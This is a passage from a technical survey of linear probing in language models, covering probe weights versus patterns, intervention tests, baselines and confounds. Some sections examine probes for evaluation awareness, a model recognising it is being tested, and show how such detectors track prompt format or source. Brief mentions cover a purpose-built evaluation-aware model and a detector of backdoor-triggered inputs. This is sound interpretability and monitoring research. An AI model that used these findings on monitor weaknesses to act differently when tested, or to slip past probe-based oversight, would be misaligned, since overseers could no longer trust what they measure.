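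Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single filter w, the pattern is

a = Cw / variance of (w·h).

In the two-channel example, multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so the pattern lies entirely on channel 1. For least squares, the pattern is proportional to c, so with a yes-or-no label it is the difference of means. The direction that reads a concept best and the direction in which the concept shifts the activations are different quantities, but one can compute either from the other.

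They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a signal and a stronger distractor overlapped in one corner. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. A penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76, but the weights were still large in a corner that contained the distractor and no signal. After conversion, the patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 or higher. Weights that cancel noise help prediction, so a penalty only partly removes them and doesn't make the weights interpretable.

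Conversion removes the weights that cancel noise, but a pattern still includes any confound in the prompts, just as the difference of means does.

### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Noise cancellation at least serves a purpose. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a less useful reason for a probe to point away from the concept: least squares gives large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Their derivation subtracts the means and then rotates the coordinates to the principal components of the activations, a set of perpendicular axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. On these axes the fitting problem splits into one small problem per axis. If z_j is example j's coordinate on an axis and f_j is its target, the weight w for that axis minimises

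Σ (w·z_j − f_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ) = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

If an axis is unrelated to the target, the covariance between its coordinate and the target would be zero with unlimited data, but in a sample of n examples it is typically about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Least squares divides this covariance by σ_v², giving a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v √n). Irrelevant axes therefore get larger weights when the activations vary less along them.

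With 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, a useful axis with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target gets a least-squares weight of 0.6/4 = 0.15. An irrelevant axis with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, seven times as much. Setting λ = 10,000, so that λ/n = 1.25, reduces the useful axis's weight to 0.11 and the irrelevant axis's to about 0.0001. A language model has thousands of axes, and only a few need to matter for a given concept, so the low-variance axes can together determine the direction of an unpenalised probe.

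The penalty can reduce accuracy, because low-variance directions can also be useful. In the two-channel example, the difference between the channels varies far less than their sum, yet it contains the whole answer, and ridge regression with λ/n = 4 already loses 16 percentage points of accuracy. A very large penalty can instead give high-variance axes large weights by chance, because the weights become proportional to the covariances, and a chance covariance grows with the standard deviation of its axis. The difference of means has the same weakness. In the layer of Llama-2-7B that Emneby and colleagues studied, the largest variance of any axis is 25,570. With 8,000 examples, that axis's chance covariance would typically be about 1.8, three times that of the useful axis above.

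### Two tests by intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on two models by changing activations along each probe's direction and comparing the output with the known correct response. They also trained a reference direction with distributed alignment search, which optimises the direction for the effects of interventions rather than for prediction.

In one test, Emneby and colleagues used a four-layer transformer that an earlier study had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. Such a process has a hidden state, here one of three, that changes at random and influences which symbol appears next. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which can be calculated exactly. They enumerated every sequence of one to eight symbols and fitted probes for the three probabilities. They then shifted the activations so that the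 probes would output different probabilities, and checked whether the model's predictions for the next symbol changed accordingly.

The other test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of real people. Each prompt had the form "{name} was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. The researchers fitted probes to 8,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, taken at the last token of the name in layer 8. They then tested each direction by interchange, replacing one person's value along it with another person's. If the model uses that direction for the birth year, its predicted decade should move to the other person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared distance, in decades, between the model's average prediction and the other person's actual decade.

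| Model and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
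| Llama-2-7B, reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, least squares predicts the target best, but intervening along its direction has almost no effect on the output. For birth years, its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as without intervention. Ridge regression predicts less well but roughly halves that loss to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained for intervention. The ridge direction is also fairly close to the reference direction, even though each ridge probe was fitted only to birth years. The angle between the two directions shrinks as the ridge penalty grows, is smallest at the penalty that works best for interventions, and then widens again.

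The covariances fit the explanation. On 3,976 of the 4,096 axes in Llama, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. A search among the 100 axes with the largest least-squares weights found no combination that changed the predicted decade. Ridge regression gave little weight to the axis with the largest variance, so it wasn't simply finding the direction of largest variance.

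Testing on new examples would have exposed the problem in one model but not the other. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama data, the error of least squares rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-back ones, while ridge regression's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, least squares still predicted held-back sequences about ten times more accurately than ridge regression, yet it remained useless for intervention. Sampling noise can't explain the main result there, because the data include every possible sequence. The researchers don't settle where those covariances come from. A single axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the squared weight, and variation that small may be little more than rounding error.

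The variances imply that swapping two people's values along the least-squares direction moves a Llama activation about a thirteenth as far as swapping them along the ridge direction. Emneby and colleagues deliberately used only naturally occurring values. Their result shows that ordinary variation along the least-squares direction doesn't determine the model's answer, but a much larger push might still have an effect.

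The evidence for ridge regression is narrower than the evidence against least squares. It comes from one language model and one small transformer, and even the best direction leaves Llama's prediction off by about two and a half decades. Both targets are continuous quantities, whereas most probes in practice classify examples with logistic regression, and there is no equivalent derivation for that yet. The researchers also chose λ by its intervention loss, on the same data they report. Someone who has only labelled prompts can't choose λ this way, and choosing it by prediction error would have favoured the wrong probe in the small transformer.

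### Which methods detect concepts best

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods for detecting concepts. It covers 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each concept, the methods learned from 144 short texts, half with the concept and half without it. The test texts included difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

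The difference of means reached an average AUROC of 0.942 and logistic regression 0.940. Wu and colleagues' method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, reached 0.938. These three scores did not differ significantly in the statistical sense, and their order depended on the layer. In the larger model, the difference of means scored higher than logistic regression at layer 20 (0.955 to 0.933) but lower at layer 31 (0.921 to 0.942).

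The first principal component of paired differences reached only 0.712. Wu and colleagues formed the pairs at random, so many of them contained two examples of the same class, whose difference does not reflect the concept. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method performs with carefully matched contrast pairs.

A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to detect most of what the best probes detected. Wu and colleagues note that their concept list leans towards individual words, which makes detection easy for any method. In addition, GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it, so a direction could partly separate the two models' writing styles. The difficult negatives reduce this advantage in the test because GPT-4o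 mini wrote those too.

The difference of means performed much worse in a later comparison with harder concepts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They computed directions of the form

w = (C_W + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

where C_W is the covariance within the classes, and varied λ. As in ridge regression, a large λ gives the difference of means and a small one corrects it strongly for the scatter of the examples. Detection was best when λ was about as large as the average variance per coordinate, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

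The type of concept probably explains much of this disagreement with AxBench. A passage about a bridge contains words that shift the activations strongly, while true and false answers to a question can use almost the same words. When they do, variation in topic easily outweighs the difference in truth, so correcting for scatter helps. But Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested each truthfulness direction on questions from TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may come from fitting that benchmark's peculiarities.

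Both studies support using the difference of means rather than the probe for steering. Wu and colleagues rated steered answers from 0 to 2 for whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The difference of means scored 0.239 and logistic regression 0.098, although the two had detected concepts equally well. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored much higher, at 0.894. Sadeghi and Becker set the same limit on how much each direction could disturb unrelated text. Under that limit, a direction near the best for detecting truthfulness had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect in the main experiment.

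Haufe and colleagues' distinction predicts the truthfulness result. A probe is a filter, and adding it to the activations also changes the channels it uses to cancel noise. In the two-channel example, steering along (1, −1) would lower channel 2, which the concept never affects. A researcher who wants to detect the concept can choose the formula that detects it best on new material. For a vector that represents what the concept changes in the model, the difference of means is a better starting point, provided the prompts are well matched and no strong, irrelevant direction dominates it.

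### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers choose the layer in different ways. Sadeghi and Becker fixed it before their experiments, at 44% of each model's depth. In a later sweep over ten depths, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model. Emneby and colleagues fitted a ridge probe at each layer of Llama-2-7B and chose layer 8, where interventions worked best. Many studies report the layer with the highest probe score, which inflates the score if the same examples are used both to choose the layer and to test the probe.

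The main options for the token position are the last token and some combination of all tokens, such as the average activation or the highest score. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the last token separated the labels better than the highest score over all tokens for both concepts in all three models.

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI compared using the last token with averaging over all tokens. Averaging was generally better on one collection of datasets, which included news articles, product reviews and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, while the last token was generally better on a second collection. EleutherAI also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. With eight sets of weights, these probes were mostly better than averaging on the first collection, but not clearly better than the last token on the second. On short biographies, the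 learned weights concentrated on words related to gender, so one can at least see what such a probe depends on.

Heidari and colleagues found that the choice of token changes the conclusion for one model, Nemotron3-49B. Their last-token probe for "this is an evaluation" had an AUROC of about 0.8 in that model's earliest layers and stayed near chance in the rest. In the other five models, the probe separated the prompts better at later layers. The earliest layers have done little processing, so surface features such as layout are a plausible source of the signal there.

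When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all tokens, Nemotron's middle and later layers separated benchmark prompts from ordinary chats, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The contrast pairs had fixed in advance which end of the direction meant "evaluation", and the honesty benchmark MASK fell at the other end. When the researchers set a cut-off using two other benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions, accuracy on MASK was below chance, so the benchmarks didn't all lie on the same side of ordinary chats. A direction that represented being tested should place them all on one side. The researchers suggest that Nemotron's training may have spread the signal over more tokens, but the reversal between benchmarks is easier to explain if the averaged score follows some other property of the prompts, such as their topic or format.

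## Working out what an empty probe would score

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes on Bielik, a family of Polish language models, to predict whether a model would answer correctly about a famous athlete or make something up. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the best layer's probe reached an AUROC of 0.706, but the same procedure scored 0.819 when the labels were shuffled and there was nothing to find.

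A probe's score needs a baseline, which is the score the same procedure reaches when something essential is missing. The usual baseline of 0.5 is too low for many published results, because test sets are small and researchers report the best score from many layers. The right baseline depends on which explanation one wants to rule out.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech could score well by identifying the word "dog" and memorising that it is a noun, without reading any part of speech from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorising with a control task. The task assigns each word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags and used wherever the word occurs. They fit the same kind of probe to the random tags and test it on new sentences. A probe can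 do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They compared a linear probe to probes with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
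| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The three probes are nearly equal on the real task, but the nonlinear ones memorise random tags almost as well as they learn the real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right. Reducing the probe with a single hidden layer to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy, which switches off random units during training, didn't help on this task.

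Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gives higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on both tasks. If so, the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same difficulty. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion.

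When a yes-or-no concept applies to a whole prompt, random labels can't be assigned word by word, so the researcher has to work out what else the probe could memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. The real probes beat this shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information besides position.

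For twelve concepts, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly a model's prediction loss responds to changes along a probe's directions, then subtracted the same measurement for a probe fitted to random labels. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the difference was positive in only 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps, but in 90% from step 64 onwards. The directions for real and random labels were therefore hard to tell apart by this measure very early in training.

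### Shuffled labels and random directions

Shuffling is the simplest control. One permutes the labels, refits the probe, scores it, and repeats this B times. The chance of getting the real score by luck is then estimated as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), none of 200 shuffles matched the real score, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

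The shuffle should preserve whatever structure the data have. That study swaps "true" and "false" only within each pair of statements. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes activations for protein data, shuffles labels only within each protein, because a shuffle across proteins would make the empty task easier than the real one for reasons unrelated to the probe. A concept vector computed from contrast pairs needs its own version. Noël flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging:

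v = (1/n) × Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), with each s_i either +1 or −1.

The prompts, the averaging and the layers stay the same, and only the meaning of the direction is gone.

Shuffling the labels only tests whether a probe's score is due to chance. If the false statements in a dataset are longer than the true ones, shuffling breaks the link between label and length as well as the link between label and falsehood, so a probe that detects length will score well above the shuffled-label baseline. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) overlooks this. Its probes for correct medical answers averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels and 0.71 to 0.77 with real ones, and the paper concludes that they detect correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states". A spurious feature that varies with correctness would have produced the same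 numbers.

A random direction tests whether the chosen one is special. One draws a vector at random, projects the test activations on it and computes the AUROC, counting whichever end does better. In a space of thousands of coordinates one might expect about 0.5, since a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction. Noël shows why the score can be well above that. If δ is the difference between the two class means, the squared distance between the classes along a random direction is on average |δ|² divided by the number of coordinates. The variance along that direction is on average the total variance divided by the same number, which therefore cancels:

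separation² ≈ |δ|² / total variance, and AUROC = Φ(separation/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If |δ|² is a sixteenth of the total variance, a random direction reaches about 0.57 however many coordinates there are. For his data Noël's formula predicted 0.570, and random directions averaged 0.599. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected this effect behind their detector of triggered inputs.

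Noël treats the sign-flipped vector as the main control and the random one as secondary. His random vectors imitate the similarity between neighbouring layers, but that similarity fades faster with distance than it does for the real vectors, which gives the random ones more independent chances at a high score. Both controls are hard to beat, and some published scores for test awareness don't beat them.

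### Untrained models, embeddings and the bare text

Fitting the same probe to a model with random weights, as Alain and Bengio did with their digit network, shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, randomised the layers above them, and still got 96.3% on parts of speech. Voita and Titov (2020) made the same kind of comparison on several tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The random layers scored high where single words nearly determine the label, as with parts of speech, where they reached 95.7% against 97.8% for the trained layers. On semantic roles, which concern who did what to whom, they reached 84.4% against 91.9%.

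A probe fitted to the token embeddings measures how well the words predict the label without any context. This baseline fails in the common case where every prompt ends in the same token and the probe reads only that token, because the embeddings are then identical and the score is 0.5 by construction. Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt avoids this and makes the baseline similar to a probe fitted to word counts.

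Researchers can also give a classifier only the text, as Wu and colleagues did with their word counter. On the harmful and harmless requests used to study refusal, Noël's word-counting classifier scored 0.993, and prompt length alone scored 0.799. Word counts also scored 0.993 on a commonly used test set for test awareness. A direction that tracks vocabulary could separate either set, so a high probe score on them is weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. The word counter was trained on the test set's own labels, while the concept vector was built without them, so these scores don't show that the word counter is better than the probe.

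The probes in Brzezinka's study passed this check. Besides the famous athletes, he used obscure real ones and invented ones, 42 of each. The number of tokens in the name separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the tokenizer, while the probes reached at least 0.99, so length can't explain the result. A probe that detected only familiarity should fail to separate the obscure athletes from the invented ones, but the probes still did so with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Either they partly detect some property of invented names, or the models are slightly familiar with the obscure athletes. The probes also separated famous from obscure real athletes, a comparison with no invented names, with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

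*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark, scores a probe by subtracting the accuracy of a baseline given only nuisance features. It then tests the difference by shuffling the labels. Logistic regression has to be refitted for every shuffle, but ridge regression doesn't, because its predictions are a fixed matrix times the list of labels. Each new shuffle therefore takes one multiplication, and according to the paper, 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take a few seconds on a laptop.

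### What choosing the best layer costs

When a probe's score is pure noise, its AUROC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative test items has the variance

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋).

Hai and Li (2026) use this formula in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* to plan audits of social bias in language models. With 200 items of each kind, the variance is 401/480,000 and the standard deviation is about 0.029. An empty probe on a layer picked in advance would score within 0.057 of 0.5 95% of the time.

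If a researcher tries an empty probe on 20 independent layers with 400 items and reports the best layer, its score will typically be near 0.56. The largest of the 20 deviations from 0.5 averages about 2.2 standard deviations, or 0.063, if a backwards ranking also counts as a success, and 0.054 if only scores above 0.5 count. One time in twenty, the largest deviation in either direction exceeds 0.087. With 42 items of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.063, and the best of 20 layers is typically about 0.14 from 0.5.

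Brzezinka measured the inflation at exactly that size by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and picking the best layer again each time. The empty probes averaged around 0.65, and their 95th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model. A single shuffle gave 0.62 to 0.64, which is too low to show how high an empty probe can score by chance.

Real layers aren't independent, because each adds only a little to the residual stream it receives. Noël estimates that the fifteen models of one published comparison had between 4.0 and 44.5 effectively independent layers, so the arithmetic above is only a rough guide. Shuffling accounts for the correlation if each shuffle repeats the whole search and applies the same permutation at every layer. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this procedure for comparisons between models and traces it to statistical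 work from 1993. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses it for a search over 29 layers. *One Mistake, Three Layers* also computes a separate threshold for each layer, because a probe can fit noise better at some depths than at others.

In the medical study, probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layers reached up to 0.622. The higher figure is the right comparison for a best-layer score. The real probes still score above it, but by less than the paper's summary suggests.

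Another remedy is to choose the layer using half of the items and score the probe at that layer on the other half. When Brzezinka did this for probes that tell famous athletes from invented ones, the scores fell from 0.990–1.000 to 0.977–0.993, so the correction lowers the score very little when the signal is strong.

A score near that of an empty probe doesn't show that the concept is absent. With 50 positive and 50 negative items, an empty probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058, so a score of 0.55 is compatible with no signal or with a fair amount of it. The highest achievable score can also be low. Hai and Li consider the case where only some texts carry any sign of the labelled attribute. If 30% do, then neither text has a sign in 49% of the pairs that make up the AUROC, and a probe that ranks all the other pairs correctly reaches only 0.755.

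### Whether the information is there, and how hard it is to get out

All these baselines assume that "does the model hold this information?" is a sensible thing to ask. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it isn't. They measure information about a label T in the activations R as mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

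the uncertainty about the label minus what remains once R is known. As with Alain and Bengio's image layers, processing can't add information, so the activations hold no more about T than the input text S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two texts produce identical activations, which is nearly certain with vectors of real numbers, one could in principle recover the text from them, and the two quantities are equal. The activations then hold exactly as much information about the label as the text does, in a trained or an untrained model.

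It follows that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. There is also no reason to prefer simple probes, since every probe gives a lower bound on the information and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising.

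Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring the gain over a simpler representation. For parts of speech in eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, uncertainty about the tags fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 given BERT's activations and 0.39 given fastText's vectors. BERT's gain over fastText was positive in five languages and slightly negative in the other six. The theory rules out a negative gain, and they attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the mapping from limited data. They call for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

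Voita and Titov measure description length, the total number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels for a small first block without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, using −log₂ p bits for a label the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

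Encoding 64 yes-or-no labels takes 64 bits without a probe. If a probe learns from eight examples to give each correct label a probability of 0.9, the total is 8 + 56 × 0.152, or about 16.5 bits. If it stays at chance until it has seen 32 examples and then reaches the same accuracy, the total is about 36.9 bits.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the two-hidden-layer probe. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

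| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Description length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags have a much longer description length. Across ten probe sizes, comparing accuracy at this layer led to the wrong conclusion in eight cases, and comparing description length in none. Description length also separates the trained model from the untrained one more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, encoding the labels from the first layer takes 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with random weights. A second method of measuring description length, which directly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights,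 agreed closely with the first.

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how much the activations help a chosen family of probes, such as all linear ones, predict a label. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any probe in the family can reach from the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest average it can reach without them. Usable information is the difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). For a balanced yes-or-no label, H_V(T) is 1 bit, so if the best linear probe gets the average down to 0.3 bits, the activations hold 0.7 bits of linearly usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Encrypting a text preserves its information but leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use, and decrypting it makes the information usable again. Similarly, a layer can make information about a concept usable by a linear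 probe when it wasn't before.

Pimentel and colleagues' theorem holds, and it rules out one kind of claim. If a prompt announces a test, for example, no one needs a probe to show that the activations contain the announcement. The theorem matters less for concepts about the model itself, such as whether its next answer will be wrong. The text and weights together determine that too, apart from random sampling, but working it out from the text alone could require simulating the model, so a simple readout from one layer is a real finding. Their advice to use the most accurate probe available suits someone estimating how much information the activations contain, but not someone looking for a direction, because a nonlinear probe can't test whether a linear function is enough.

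Hewitt and Liang's comparison is also still useful, although they were wrong to assume that a control score depends only on the probe. Description length is the better measure when probes reach similar accuracies, but it still depends on the family of probes, and what is easy for a probe to extract may not be easy for the model's later layers to use. It also doesn't guard against confounds. If a question mark gives away the label, a probe can learn to use it from a handful of examples, which makes the description very short.

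## Separating the concept from the format and vocabulary of the prompts

Testing whether a probe relies on a confound requires prompts that have either the confound or the concept, but not both, such as an ordinary request laid out like an exam question, or a test item that reads like chat. Shuffling the labels can't expose a confound, and a text-only baseline can show that one exists but not whether the probe relies on it.

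### Four cells instead of two

A crossed design contains every combination of the concept and the suspected feature. With a yes-or-no concept and two formats, there are four groups of prompts, or cells. Let c be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let f be 1 for one format and −1 for the other. The mean activation of a cell is then

m(c, f) = μ + cu + fv + cfz,

where μ is the overall mean, u is the shift due to the concept, v is the shift due to the format, and z is whatever the concept does differently in the two formats.

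A common way to build a test-awareness probe is to compare benchmark questions, cell (1, 1), with chat, cell (−1, −1). The difference between their means is 2u + 2v, which mixes the effect of the concept (u) with that of the format (v), so u can't be recovered from it alone. With all four cells, averaging over the formats before subtracting gives 2u. The difference is 2u + 2z within one format and 2u − 2z within the other, so comparing the two shows whether the concept has the same direction in both formats.

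Devbunova (2026) built such a design for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The chat consisted of users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For the third cell, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The fourth cell held test items that look like conversation, taken from *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a set of 8,860 dialogue problems adapted from English listening exams for Chinese students.

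She first trained a logistic regression to distinguish benchmark questions from chat, using 1,076 prompts of each kind matched for length, and applied it to the other two cells. She then trained a second probe on all four cells. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and chat | Trained on all four cells |
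|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe sorted the prompts by format in both new cells at every layer she lists. Length can't explain this, because she had matched it in training. DeepSeek's writing style can't either, because when DeepSeek rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation". Pre-filled answers in some of the benchmark-style rewrites had hidden part of the format effect. With those answers left in, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as "evaluation".

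The 94.5% figure is hard to interpret because the label "deployment" describes where a prompt came from. A chat request rewritten as a question with four lettered options looks like a test question to anyone who doesn't know its origin, so even a model that recognised tests perfectly well might treat it as one. The result shows that benchmark format is enough to make this probe classify a prompt as "evaluation". It can't show whether the model also has a representation of being tested that doesn't depend on format, and Devbunova doesn't claim that the model lacks one.

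### What training on all four cells repairs

The second probe's figures don't show whether it recognises tests or only the sources of the prompts. Devbunova concludes from them that the probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. But she tested it on a fifth of the same pooled data, so every prompt she tested it on came from a source it had seen in training. All the "deployment" prompts, rewritten or not, began as ShareGPT messages, and all the "evaluation" prompts came from three benchmarks and MuTual.

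The conversational test items make this a serious possibility. A MuTual problem originally shows a dialogue and asks which of four replies makes sense, but Devbunova kept only the first turn. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a man at a restaurant tells a woman that she has forgotten her phone. Nothing in that sentence indicates a test, yet the second probe labelled 100% of such items "evaluation", so it must have used something else that they share. MuTual's grammar and vocabulary are simple because the exams are for learners, and the turns record one person speaking to another rather than a user addressing an assistant. The turns are also shorter than the ShareGPT messages, because the length matching covered only the first probe's two training cells.

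Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests for testing models. Neither probe classified any of them as "evaluation". She takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors, and it is also the second probe's only test on unfamiliar sources. A harmful request could come from a real user, but so could a MuTual item such as the remark about a forgotten phone, and the probe classified all of the MuTual items as evaluation. Familiarity with the source explains both results. An explanation based on a general concept of being tested would also need a reason why the probe counts a bare line of dialogue as a test but not a harmful request from a benchmark.

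The repair therefore shows only that a linear function can group these five sources by label despite their formats. A stronger test would hold out whole sources, for example by training with MuTual and testing on other conversational test items and on chat from a source other than ShareGPT.

Contrast pairs such as those of Heidari and colleagues avoid the problem of sources, because both prompts contain the same task and only the wrapper, the text around it, changes. But the direction can still reflect the wrapper's words, and Noël found that different wrappers for the same concept give poorly aligned directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested four contrastive directions on a stricter target, whether a purpose-built model would emit a particular marker. The directions' median AUROCs over four sets of prompts were between 0.45 and 0.56. One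 direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so it would have looked successful if tested only on that benchmark.

### When the label and the source are the same thing

When researchers don't have a crossed design, they sometimes try to remove a confound afterwards by estimating its effect on the activations and subtracting it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this for three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They used 250 problems each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation of some observations). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe distinguished the three kinds with 100% accuracy.

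Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression that predicts each activation from the problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and kept only the part of each activation that the regression didn't predict. A new probe on these remainders was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the entire separation comes from format.

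That conclusion doesn't follow, because every deductive problem comes from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. Regressing out the source subtracts each source's mean activation, which here is also each reasoning type's mean. Suppose two LogiQA problems score 5 and 7 along some direction, and two ARC problems score 1 and 3. The means are 6 and 2, so after subtraction both pairs become −1 and 1. Once three equally large classes have the same mean, the best fit for logistic regression on the full data sets all weights to zero, so accuracy would have dropped to chance whether the first probe relied on each source's layout or on a representation of each reasoning type.

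Sahoo and colleagues concede that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only option count and length. Even then, the probe could still be detecting topic or vocabulary, which also differ among the three benchmarks. When they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. They also tested option count separately and report 33.3% accuracy. Since only αNLI has two options, option count alone should classify two thirds of the problems correctly, which suggests that something went wrong in the fit.

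They present two further results as evidence that the model has no distinct modes of reasoning. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of each mode and found that 42.5% of the texts were closest to the intended one. They call this barely above chance, but with several hundred texts it is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%, so it isn't a null result, though the comparison may reflect the texts' topics rather than their modes of reasoning.

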